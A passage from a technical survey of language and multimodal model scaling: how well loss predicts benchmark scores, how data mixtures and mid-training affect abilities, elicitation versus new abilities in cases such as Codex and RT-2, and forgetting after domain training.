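This comparison probably covers the easier tests, because the direct law's average error over all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%. The law was off by half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, but by 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its forecast also covered a short range compared with Bu and colleagues' 130-fold extrapolation of loss.

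When Krajewski and colleagues let the number of tokens per parameter vary, they replaced the single compute term with one term for model size and one for data, as in the standard loss formula but without a floor. The error on held-out runs rose to 6.4%. They also trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web text. The direct law fitted eight benchmarks about as well as before, so its form carried over to the new data. But these models scored at chance on code and maths, because C4 contains little of either.

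For multimodal models, the best evidence that loss predicts scores comes from instruction tuning. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Law for Multimodal Large Language Model Supervised Fine-Tuning*, attached the same pretrained vision encoder to 60 language models with 50 million to 8 billion parameters. They tuned all of them on the same collection of 3.7 million examples and tested them every 1,000 steps, which gave 1,560 checkpoints. They then fitted the average score P, in percent, to the training loss L:

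$$P = 6.64 + \frac{80 - 6.64}{1 + 1.57\,L^{2.12}}$$

By this formula, lowering the loss from 3 to 2 raises the score from 11% to 16%, while lowering it from 2 to 1 raises it from 16% to 35%. The curve accounted for 98% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.98), though it fit some kinds of question less closely than others.

| Tests | Examples | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Reading text in images | OCRBench, TextVQA | 0.98 |
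| Charts and documents | ChartQA, DocVQA | 0.97 |
| High-resolution photographs | RealWorld-QA, MME-RealWorld | 0.93 |
| General questions about pictures | MME, VQAv2, GQA | 0.88 |

If scores across the checkpoints had a standard deviation of 15 points, the curve would typically miss by about 2 points at an R² of 0.98 and by about 5 at an R² of 0.88. That is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one, but not to choose between data mixtures whose scores differ by one or two points, as in the DecoupleMix experiments.

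The curve also provides little information about stronger models. Average scores in the study rarely exceeded 60%, so the data don't show where the curve levels off. Zhang and colleagues required the ceiling to be at least 80%, and the fitted ceiling was exactly 80% for every group of tests, so it came from this rule, not from the scores. They checked the fit by splitting the checkpoints at random into five groups, but checkpoints from the same run can fall into different groups, which makes the check easier than predicting a new model's scores.

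Under this formula, a two-stage forecast is most sensitive to errors in predicted loss in the range where a model is improving fastest, which is often where a developer most wants a forecast. Near a loss of 1, where the curve is steep, an error of 0.06 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 2.2 points. Near a loss of 3, the same error changes it by only 0.2 points.

Zhang and colleagues gave another formula a harder test. It predicts benchmark scores without the loss, using the language model's scores on text benchmarks before tuning, its size, and the amount of tuning data. They fitted it to models of up to 3 billion parameters, then predicted the scores of models with 7 and 14 billion. All three predictions were too low, by 0.8 to 1.6 points. Text scores mattered most, and among models with similar text scores, extra parameters added little.

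### One loss or two hundred

Average loss on one dataset combines many skills, while a benchmark may depend on only a few. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (Li, Gu and Zhang, 2026) therefore keeps the S-shaped curve but predicts each score from a weighted sum of losses on different validation sets instead of the single loss L. The prediction for a maths benchmark can then rely mostly on losses on mathematical text, while the prediction for a general exam can draw on several subjects.

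Their method, called CAMEL, is for mid-training, a phase between general pretraining and final tuning in which specialised data gets more weight. It works in two steps:

1. Fit the weights for each benchmark, using many checkpoints from each training run. These data are cheap, because one run supplies many pairs of losses and scores.
2. Fit a mixture law that predicts the weighted sum of losses from the model's size and data mixture. This takes far more compute, because every new mixture needs a new run.

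Li and colleagues report that the combined law predicts benchmark scores from a data mixture with low error on 14 text benchmarks. They fitted it to mixture-of-experts models with up to 7 billion parameters, then used it to choose a data mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active. The larger model's average score was up to 3% higher than with mixtures from earlier methods, and the search took about half the compute.

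An accurate fit needed more than 200 validation sets, and so more than 200 weights for each benchmark. With that many weights, a formula can fit chance patterns in the checkpoints, so the result on the larger model is better evidence than the fit. The need for so many losses also suggests that a single loss is not a good measure of ability under every mixture.

### Tasks that follow no simple curve

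Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 text tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse as loss fell, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

The other 61% of tasks aren't necessarily unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues count sudden improvements as failures even when they follow an S-shaped curve, because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. Gadre and colleagues claimed that the average error over many tasks is predictable, which can be true even if most single tasks are erratic, because much of the noise cancels out. Krajewski and colleagues chose twelve popular benchmarks and left out results near chance. The 39%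 figure matters more to a developer who needs one particular ability than to one who wants a higher average.

The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a short passage. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another public collection, fell on the same curve of HellaSwag score against loss. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models scored much better at any given loss, probably because a model can be bad at predicting code without being worse at everyday English. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, changing the measure of loss reversed whether C4 or RedPajama looked better.

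Small changes in the experiment can have similar effects. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks across two sets of models, one of them from DataDecide, the public collection of small models. They show three tasks on which the trend differed between the sets, even though they measured loss on C4 for both. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in one set and improved steadily in the other, where the questions had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared when the losses covered a wider range.

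### Better at captions, no better at questions

The clearest negative result for multimodal models comes from Liew and colleagues. Their models reached a lower caption loss when captions entered training later, and the team also tested whether those models gave better answers.

Because the models had only been pretrained, they might answer "yes" to every yes-or-no question. Liew and colleagues therefore turned each question in MME (yes-or-no questions about images) and GQA (questions about objects in photographs) into statements, one for each possible answer. They then checked whether the model gave the correct statement the highest probability. For DocVQA, they measured the model's perplexity on the correct answer.

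Three public instruction-tuned models ranked in the same order on the rewritten questions as on the original tests. The paper's own models scored higher with the image than without it, usually by about 10 points on MME, so the tests measure some use of the image.

The table gives rank correlations between score and loss across training schedules. A value of 1 means that the schedules rank in the same order by score and by loss, and −1 means that the two orders are opposite.

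| Score | Compared with | Sign if lower loss helps | 300 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag accuracy | text loss | − | −0.94 | −1.00 |
| LAMBADA perplexity | text loss | + | +0.94 | +0.70 |
| MME accuracy | caption loss | − | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| GQA accuracy | caption loss | − | +0.37 | −0.40 |
| DocVQA perplexity | caption loss | + | −0.31 | +0.80 |

LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Scores on both text benchmarks tracked text loss, while the correlation between vision scores and caption loss changed sign between the two model sizes. But there were only six schedules for the smaller model and five for the larger. With five, only a perfect rank correlation would pass the usual 5% significance test, so the vision correlations don't show whether caption loss matters.

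The differences in score were also small. On MME, the smaller model's scores varied by 1.8 points across schedules, and with 1,158 pairs of statements, each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance. GQA has more questions, but two of these schedules differed by 4.1 points on it when their caption losses were only 0.007 nats apart. Something other than caption loss clearly affected that score, perhaps random variation between training runs.

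Between the two model sizes, text loss and caption loss both fell, and average scores improved on all three vision tests. MME rose by about 2.5 points, GQA by 2.6, and perplexity on DocVQA answers fell from 3.9 to 2.9. Liew and colleagues suggest that answering questions takes both language and vision, so improving one at the expense of the other gains little.

That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The smaller model that finished on captions alone could barely predict ordinary text, yet it scored 67.7% on MME, compared with 67.0% when captions were present from the start. Perhaps the rewritten statements are similar enough to captions that a model can rank them without much other knowledge of language.

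### Why the two multimodal studies disagree

| | Zhang and colleagues | Liew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | Instruction tuning | Pretraining |
| Differences between models | Size, base language model, amount of tuning | Order of the data, at two sizes |
| Loss | Training loss on instruction data | Held-out loss on captions |
| Range of loss | About 3 nats | 0.16 nats (300 million) and 0.10 nats (1 billion) |
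| MME and GQA format | The model writes an answer | The model ranks statements |

Differences in the range of loss that studies cover may explain much of the disagreement. Suppose loss predicts scores with a typical error of 2 points. If the models' predicted scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, R² will be about 0.98. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, R² will be about 0.2, and the correlation in a sample of five or six models could easily have the wrong sign. So the strong correlation that Zhang and colleagues found and the weak ones in the table above could come from the same relationship between loss and scores.

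Whether lower loss means better benchmark scores also depends on the data used to measure the loss. Instruction data consists of questions and answers, so a model that gets better at predicting it is improving at a task close to the benchmark's. A caption describes whatever its writer chose to mention. A model can lower its caption loss by learning the style of captions, which won't help it answer whether a cup is to the left of a plate.

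Test format probably explains some of the rest. Zhang and colleagues note that small models have trouble giving the direct "yes" or "no" that MME requires. Tuning teaches them to do so and also lowers the training loss, which would strengthen the correlation even if their vision did not improve. Zhang and colleagues also found the weakest link between loss and score in the group of tests that includes MME and GQA, so the studies are closer on those two tests than their headline results suggest. They differ more on DocVQA.

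A direct test would take the models trained on Liew and colleagues' schedules, tune them all on the same instruction data, and compare their scores in both formats. It would also need several runs of each schedule to separate the effect of caption loss from chance.

### When the data changes, so does the curve

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, propose a rule that would reconcile many of these results. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints of text models, they plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points for models trained on one dataset fell along a single curve:

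$$L_{\text{test}} = K\,(L_{\text{val}} - E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

L_val is the loss on general text, and L_test is the loss on correct answers. The two E terms are the lowest losses that models trained on that dataset can reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Models trained for longer move down the curve.

They then changed one part of the recipe at a time. Model size, context length and optimiser settings hardly moved the curve, and a new tokeniser usually moved it only a little. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network, moved it only slightly. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot, and just removing duplicates from a dataset called The Pile moved it slightly. So if two models have trained on the same data and have the same loss, they should do about equally well on the tests, whatever their size or design. Earlier studies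 of image classifiers, which inspired the work, had similarly found that most changes to training left the relationship between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar pictures intact, but more diverse data improved it.

The result covers only the first step from loss to benchmark score, because L_test is itself a loss. The Mamba models followed the curve closely on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, without scoring above chance. A model can assign increasing probability to the right answer while still assigning more to a wrong one. Predicting accuracy from L_test requires another S-shaped curve, with the problems that flat ends and noise cause.

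The rule also has exceptions even when the data stays the same. Ge and colleagues trained with two batch sizes and got almost the same loss but different accuracy on screen coordinates. A rare skill can change a lot with little effect on the loss, because the loss is averaged over all tokens. Liew and colleagues' schedules used nearly the same data in different orders, so the rule can explain their results only if "the same data" also means the same order.

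Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the rule may also be too strict in one respect. Their language models first trained on several different text collections, then all trained on the same multimodal data, which was also used to measure the loss. One curve fitted nearly all the variation in scores after tuning. Using the same multimodal data for training and for measuring loss may matter more than which text the models trained on earlier.

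A data mixture that gives a lower validation loss than another may still score lower on benchmarks, because it may be on a worse curve relating loss to score. In Shukor and colleagues' text models, for example, the mixture weights that minimised average loss over the training domains did not give the best MMLU score. A mixture law that predicts loss accurately will therefore find the best mixture only if the loss it predicts tracks benchmark scores.

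The same caution applies to adding images. A developer can use Wu and colleagues' compensation rule to match the text loss of a text-only model. But going by Mayilvahanan and colleagues' results, equal loss doesn't guarantee equal scores on text benchmarks, because the two models trained on different mixtures. The difference in scores may be small, since both models train on the same kind of text, but a developer would have to run the benchmarks to find out. When the mixture changes a lot, it is safer to measure scores directly on a series of small models, or to predict them from many losses as Li and colleagues do.

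### The same pretraining loss and a much higher score

Scores can also change while the base model's loss stays the same, because they depend partly on how much computing a developer allows at test time. For example, a developer can allow the model several attempts at each problem. Krajewski and colleagues measured how often at least one of k attempts at a programming problem passed its tests. The negative logarithm of this rate fell roughly as a power of k, and it fell faster for models trained with more compute.

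Training after pretraining can have a larger effect. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its o3, which reasons at length before it answers. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces whole answers and training reinforces the ones that earn a high reward. The article draws on internal loss measurements that OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026.

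Lorica doesn't name the index, but the numbers fit the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining results from 59 benchmarks into one scale. GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6 on that index, with an uncertainty range of 123.0 to 128.8, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. If Lorica used this index, the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is larger than the gap of about 13 points between o3 and Claude Fable 5.

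The pair shows that a model can improve greatly without a lower pretraining loss. A lower loss could still help, because a better base model might have gained even more from the same reinforcement learning. The comparison also isn't controlled, since o3 also uses more computation on each answer and OpenAI may have changed other parts of the recipe.

A loss forecast is of limited use for predicting how a finished product will perform. A developer might predict the next base model's loss almost perfectly and still be far off on its final scores, because most of the uncertainty comes from what happens after pretraining. This also affects proposals to slow AI development by limiting pretraining. According to Lorica, Anthropic has pointed out that such a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning.

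## Whether added domain data gives a fixed model a new ability

Suppose a developer trains a finished language model on several billion more tokens of code, and its score on a programming test rises from 5% to 30%. The architecture has not changed, so the extra training must have caused the rise. The model may have gained a new ability, it may have become more likely to use an ability it already had (elicitation), or it may only have learned the test's format, such as answering with a letter from A to D.

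A few thousand examples may be enough to elicit an ability, but elicitation can't take the model beyond what its earlier training supplied. Teaching it a new ability usually takes far more data.

### How to tell the difference

The easiest way to check whether a model already has an ability is to put a few solved examples in its prompt, which is called few-shot prompting. Wu and colleagues tried this with their models trained on text and images. Their 3-billion-parameter model got 50.4% of MME's yes-or-no questions right when given only the question, about what guessing would give, and 59.9% when also given three solved examples. Its parameters hadn't changed, so the examples must have brought out something it could already do. Their 71-million-parameter model stayed near 50% either way, perhaps because it lacked the ability or because it was too small to use examples in a prompt. A failed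 few-shot test is therefore weak evidence that an ability is missing.

A stronger check is to fine-tune the original model and the retrained one on the same small amount of task data, then compare them again. If the gap disappears, the extra data probably gave the retrained model only a familiarity that is easy to acquire.

It also helps to test the model on types of task missing from the added data. A model that has learned to program should handle kinds of programs it has not practised, whereas one that has only learned a question format will often fail when the format changes.

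None of this shows that the domain data was responsible, since more training of any kind tends to improve a model. To test that, researchers need to train a second copy of the original model for just as long on general data and compare it with the domain-trained model.

These checks measure a difference of degree, because light tuning gradually becomes teaching as examples are added, with no natural boundary between the two. A workable definition is that an ability is new if the original model can't show it after a few examples and a little tuning, but the retrained model can, even on types of task it wasn't trained on. Anyone who uses this definition has to specify how much tuning is allowed.

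### Models that had practised for the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave the same tuning to 56 public base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They did this to study the effect of "training on the test task", which means using knowledge of a test's tasks during training, for example by adding question-and-answer data to pretraining or choosing a data mixture based on its benchmark scores. This is within the rules, unlike training on the test questions themselves.

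Developers' reports began to mention such practices in late 2023, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models from before and after November 2023. They fitted the accuracy A on each benchmark with

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here C is pretraining compute, r is the score from guessing, and c_e is the point at which models start to do better than guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute.

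They then tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other benchmarks for multiple-choice tests and about 600,000 worked problems for maths. The table gives the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

| Test | Gap before tuning | Gap after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
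| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

None of the gaps that remained after tuning was statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also created the gap deliberately by tuning only some of the older models. Those models gained a lead over the others of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, which disappeared once the others received the same tuning.

The newer models' lead on the multiple-choice tests came almost entirely from being better at choosing from a list of options, and they did not clearly know more. ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag normally don't list the options. Instead, the model's answer is the one it rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In this format, the newer models had no significant lead on either test, and their lead on MMLU also disappeared.

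The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Each model made three passes through about 200 million tokens of maths problems, which is enough to teach some mathematics as well as the format. If the tuning taught the ability, the models may have differed before it even though they scored equally afterwards. The equal scores still show that a developer could supply whatever the older models lacked with a tiny fraction of the compute used for pretraining.

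Practice also made abilities appear in smaller models. Before tuning, the older models started to beat guessing on MMLU at about 10²² FLOPs. After tuning on 64,000 practice questions, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth of the compute. A linear fit to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%. A smoother scoring rule had not removed the jump, so some apparent emergence on this test came from models that had the relevant knowledge but could not yet handle the format.

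How much later training can elicit from a base model seems to depend on the subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best finished models built with the same amount of pretraining compute. The base models were already close to the best finished ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below them on difficult maths problems and on following instructions. Later training evidently adds little knowledge of the kind MMLU-Pro tests. It adds a lot in maths, though the comparison doesn't show how much of that the base models already had in some form.

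### Codex and the ability to program

OpenAI's Codex, from 2021, is a much clearer case of an ability that came from data. OpenAI took models with GPT-3's design and up to 12 billion parameters and trained them further on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub. To test them, its researchers wrote 164 small programming problems by hand, so that the solutions would not already be online. Each problem in this set, called HumanEval, gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. An answer counts as correct only if the code passes a series of tests.

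With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems, while a 12-billion-parameter GPT model without the extra training solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex produced at least one working solution for 70.2%. More tuning on self-contained functions raised the single-attempt score to 37.7%.

Familiarity with the format can't explain much of the difference between GPT-3 and Codex. Continuing a half-written function is ordinary next-token prediction, so a model that could program would probably solve at least a few of the problems. GPT-3 could already write very simple programs from such descriptions, so the ability was not entirely new, but Codex was far better at it.

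The best evidence against elicitation comes from comparing starting weights. OpenAI found that models starting from GPT's weights learned faster but ended up no better than models trained on the same code from random weights. A network with random weights has no ability to elicit, so the code data must have been enough to produce it.

OpenAI did not train a control model on more web text for the same length of time, but given the score of zero, more web text seems unlikely to have closed the gap. Tests on unfamiliar tasks, however, showed that the new ability was narrow. When the researchers chained simple text operations together in one description, each extra operation cut the pass rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

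A descendant of Codex powered the first version of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Model developers now routinely include code in the training data of general models.

### RT-2 and the ability to move a robot arm

In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 trained vision-language models to output robot arm movements, which they had never produced before. It represented each movement as eight numbers, covering the change in the hand's position and rotation, the gripper, and whether to stop. It divided each continuous quantity into 256 steps, so a movement became a short string of tokens. A model with up to 55 billion parameters could then learn to answer a camera image and an instruction with a movement, just as it answered questions with words. The training mixed robot demonstrations with the web data that the model had learned from earlier.

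The evaluation of RT-2 included about 6,000 trials. On familiar tasks, RT-2 did about as well as its predecessor RT-1, a much smaller model that had learned from the same demonstrations but without the large-scale training on web images and text. In unfamiliar situations, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. RT-2 could also follow instructions that no demonstration had covered. For example, it chose a rock when asked to pick out an object that would serve as an improvised hammer.

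Robot data gave RT-2 a new ability, control of the arm, since a few examples in a prompt would hardly have taught the original model which numbers close this particular gripper around a can. RT-2 learned no movements that were missing from the demonstrations, however. Its knowledge that a rock can do a hammer's job came from the web data, and robot training elicited that knowledge by giving the model a new way to act on it.

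Starting weights mattered far more for RT-2 than for Codex. A version of RT-2 trained from random weights did very badly, probably because there was too little data. Codex had enough code to learn programming from scratch, but even 17 months of robot demonstrations from an office kitchen couldn't teach a large network what the world's objects look like. When domain data is scarce, most of the resulting ability has to come from earlier training.

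RT-2 introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for a class of systems. Later systems in this class, such as the open model OpenVLA (2024), also represent movements as tokens.

### Adding the domain before the final tuning

Neither of these cases had a full set of controls. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, ran a more careful experiment with small text models. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens, mostly web text from C4, and mixed in specialised data partway through, a stage called mid-training. A control model continued on C4 alone for the same number of tokens. They then fine-tuned all the models in the same way on a target dataset and measured the loss, averaged over five runs.

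These are the results for the 1-billion-parameter model. "Matching" data means the mid-training mixture closest in kind to the target.

| Target of the final tuning | Loss after web text only | Loss after matching mid-training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | −13% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.942 | 0.851 | −10% |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 1.858 | 1.856 | −0.1% |
| General instructions (LIMA) | 3.316 | 3.316 | none |

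Mid-training improved results on code and maths because ordinary web text contains little that resembles them. Data from the wrong domain barely helped, with maths data doing nothing for code and code data lowering the maths loss by less than 2%. Across all pairs of mid-training and target data, the gain was larger when the mid-training data's token frequencies were closer to the target's than C4's were. In the smallest models, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement.

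Liu and colleagues started each mixture at a different point to avoid repeating data, so the model saw different amounts of each domain. By the stated proportions, it saw about 23 billion tokens of code, 10 billion of maths, 9 billion of general knowledge and 2 billion of instructions. More instruction data might have had a larger effect. But general knowledge had nearly as many tokens as maths and produced almost no gain, so quantity can't fully explain the differences between domains.

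The gains in code and maths passed two of the checks, since all the models had the same final tuning and the control had the same compute. However, the experiment measured loss rather than how many programs worked or how many problems the model solved. A model could lower its loss on Python partly by learning how Python files usually look. Liu and colleagues also found that models with and without mid-training had similar internal representations after fine-tuning, which suggests that mid-training mainly gave the models a better starting point for fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that domain data lets a fixed model learn the domain better from the same final tuning, but it doesn't establish that the model can do something it previously couldn't.

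The timing of the code data mattered as well as the amount. Liu and colleagues also tried switching to only code late in training, after 83 billion tokens. That model saw about 45 billion tokens of code, nearly twice as many as the model with a 20% share from early on. Yet for the 160-million-parameter models, the late switch gave a final loss on Python of 2.219, which was worse than the early mixture's 2.134 but better than the 2.314 with no code. In a further test, an 80% share of code gave the best result when it started early, but did worse than a 10% share when it started after 105 billion tokens.

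Including domain data in pretraining can help even when a model will later be fine-tuned on the same data. In experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, a collection of 300 million tokens of symbolic music, chemistry or mathematical proofs was repeated many times to make up a few percent of the pretraining data. After fine-tuning on the same collection, these models had a loss 0.8 to 2.0% lower than models that trained on it only during fine-tuning. The gain was largest for music notation, which is very unlike web text, and smallest for chemistry, which is closer to it. Scores on related benchmarks were usually a few points higher. One reason for the gains is that the general text mixed in with the repeated examples made them harder to memorise, so the model overfitted less during fine-tuning. Both models could fine-tune on the domain data without limit, so familiarity with it can't explain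 the gap. But a loss 2% lower means the model learned the same material better, which is hardly a new ability.

### Pictures that help with text puzzles

An ability that transferred from one kind of data to another would be harder to dismiss as practice for the test. Wu and colleagues report such a case, using the parts of SpatialEval that ask about mazes and maps described entirely in words. The table gives the text-only model's accuracy in percent, then the change in percentage points for models trained on the same 250 billion text tokens plus some multimodal data.

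| Active parameters | Text only | With 25 billion multimodal tokens | With 50 billion | With 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| 128 million | 27.9 | −1.1 | −2.8 | +2.3 |
| 340 million | 26.4 | +9.0 | +3.8 | +6.0 |
| 590 million | 29.9 | +3.1 | +6.2 | +9.1 |
| 874 million | 32.7 | +2.3 | +5.3 | +0.4 |
| 3 billion | 36.0 | +3.3 | +2.1 | +5.5 |

The two smallest models showed no consistent gain, while all twelve comparisons at the larger sizes favoured the models trained on images. The advantage does seem to require a model of a certain size, but it does not grow steadily beyond 340 million parameters, although Wu and colleagues conclude that it widens with size. With the most multimodal data, the gain was 9.1 points at 590 million parameters, 0.4 at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion.

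The models with pictures also trained for up to 30% longer. The team saved scores throughout training and kept the learning rate steady after the warm-up, so the 3-billion-parameter models can be compared at equal total tokens instead.

| Total training tokens | Text only | With pictures (0.3 multimodal tokens per text token) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 37.9 | 35.9 |
| 225 billion | 40.3 | 39.0 |
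| 250 billion | 36.0 | 41.9 |

The text-only model was ahead at two of these three points. Its score then dropped by more than four points over the last 25 billion tokens, which made the final comparison unusually favorable to the model with pictures. Across all ten checkpoints up to 250 billion tokens, the model with pictures led at six, and by 2.0 points on average. This advantage is modest, but the model was trained on almost a quarter less text.

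The question format is unlikely to explain the difference between the models, since every model got one solved example in its prompt and the pictures gave no practice at mazes described in words. But nobody tuned the two models equally on such puzzles, and the text-only model might have caught up quickly if they had. The text that came with the pictures could also be responsible, since captions often say what is next to what. Separating the effect of the pictures from that of the text would require testing a model trained on the same text with the images blanked out. The results so far support some transfer of spatial skill into text, but they don't prove a new ability.

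### Visual ability that starts in text

Transfer in the opposite direction, from text to images, has been tested with better controls. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested which kinds of text best prepare a language model for images. They pretrained many language models on different text. They then connected each one to a pretrained vision encoder using the same million captioned images, and tuned it on the same 3.5 million instruction examples, about 2 million of which included images. Most comparisons used models with 3 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens of text, so the models had equal compute as well as equal tuning.

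In one experiment, 16 models were each trained on a single source of text. The models that did best on tests of counting, spatial relations and visual puzzles were trained either on text rich in reasoning, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text rich in descriptions of the visible world, such as writing about art and food.

Han and colleagues varied the shares of visual description and reasoning text in the data. A small amount of visual description helped, but more of it soon made little difference. Reasoning text kept improving visual performance until it made up about 75% of the data. The best mixture in a finer search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

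The effects were rather small. Across that search, average scores on 16 visual benchmarks ranged from 30.7% to 32.7%. Every run used the same random seed, so scores for neighbouring mixtures may differ only by chance. A second series used six practical sources and 50 billion tokens. In that series, moving from the best mixture for language towards the best for vision raised visual accuracy from 32.4% to 33.4% and lowered text accuracy from 53.0% to 52.1%. A mixture in between reached 33.3% visual accuracy and kept text accuracy at 52.7%.

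As the share of reasoning text increased, scores on tests that rely on reasoning rose similarly with three quite different vision encoders, while perception scores followed no common pattern. Perception scores also fell most when Han and colleagues removed the visual training examples aimed at perception, particularly on reading text and charts. No specialised source of text consistently helped perception, and broad web text worked best.

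Text therefore seems to teach the reasoning, and visual training lets the model apply it to pictures. The role of the image data here is elicitation, because a fairly small set of images brought out something the model had learned from text. Visual perception still has to come from images, and much of it was already in the pretrained encoder. This fits the finding that text does very little to lower caption loss, since predicting a caption depends more on recognising what is in the picture than on reasoning about it.

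A model can sometimes guess the answer to a visual question from its wording, so it would also help to check how much such guesses contribute to the measured gain. Han and colleagues trained models on visual instructions without the images and found that the models could "hack" some visual tasks through language alone. Better reasoning from text might improve these guesses as well as real visual reasoning, so part of the gain may be unrelated to vision.

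### What the new data costs

Training on a new domain can damage what a model already knew, and average scores can hide the damage. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared answers question by question. They counted forgetting as the share F of questions that a model got right before further training and wrong afterwards. Some of those changes are just lucky guesses that did not repeat, so for questions with k options they subtract the number that guessing would produce:

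$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

The two values of a are the model's accuracy before and after the added training. Suppose a model scores 70% on four-option questions both times, but 12% of its answers changed from right to wrong and another 12% from wrong to right. Guessing accounts for 3 percentage points of the right-to-wrong changes, so the model forgot the answers to 9% of the questions.

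Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and further training. These included Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain its general models on code and on mathematics. Forgetting was low to moderate and spread over many subjects. It was greater in the maths models than in the code models, and lower in larger models. The new domain data did little to improve performance outside the domain.

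A model can also appear to lose an ability it still has. Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that many came from poorer instruction-following. For example, a code model asked who had been president might answer and then continue into a block of code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Some of the knowledge that seemed forgotten had therefore become harder to elicit. Some of the apparent gains elsewhere likewise came from existing knowledge becoming easier to elicit.

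The mid-training experiments suggest one way to limit the cost, which is to keep general text in the mixture. In the 160-million-parameter models, an abrupt switch to code followed by fine-tuning on Python left the loss on web text at 5.369. With the early 20% share of code it was 5.079, lower even than the 5.254 of the model that had seen no code before its fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues explain this with a bound on how much the general loss J_P can rise during the final tuning:

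$$\Delta J_P \le -\eta \sum_t \langle \nabla J_P, \nabla J_T \rangle + L_P\,\eta\,\bigl(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^{*}\bigr)$$

J_T is the loss on the target domain, η is the step size and L_P is a constant that limits how sharply the general loss can curve. The first term is harmful when improving on the target moves the parameters in a direction that makes general prediction worse. The second grows with the gap between the model's starting loss on the target, J_T(θ₀), and the lowest loss it could reach, J_T*. A model already trained on some code has less left to learn in the final tuning, so that tuning can do less damage. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes plain gradient descent, but it fits the measurements.

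Adjusting the data worked less well in a study of larger models. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven finished models from three families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on legal and medical data. They used instruction tuning and preference tuning (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), not continued pretraining. They measured what a model can do with ideal prompting, what it does by default, and how reliably it carries out instructions. One 80-billion-parameter model looked unharmed by legal training on the usual tests, gaining 0.4% on MMLU-Pro and 0.7% on a test of instruction-following, but its performance across languages fell by 16.4%.

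The models lost abilities even though half of the 60,000 examples in their instruction data were general. Changing the data helped some abilities but not others, and the losses did not depend on the data being legal or medical. Preference tuning did less damage than instruction tuning and could restore part of what instruction tuning had removed. Thede and colleagues also constrained the training to keep the model closer to its original state, which reduced forgetting but gave up some of the gains the training was meant to produce.

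## Whether past trends forecast the next generation of models

A scaling law tells a developer what to expect from the same recipe with more compute. A trend over calendar time mixes two things, because from one year to the next developers buy more compute and also change the recipe. The formula that Wu and colleagues used for text loss keeps them apart:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{K}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

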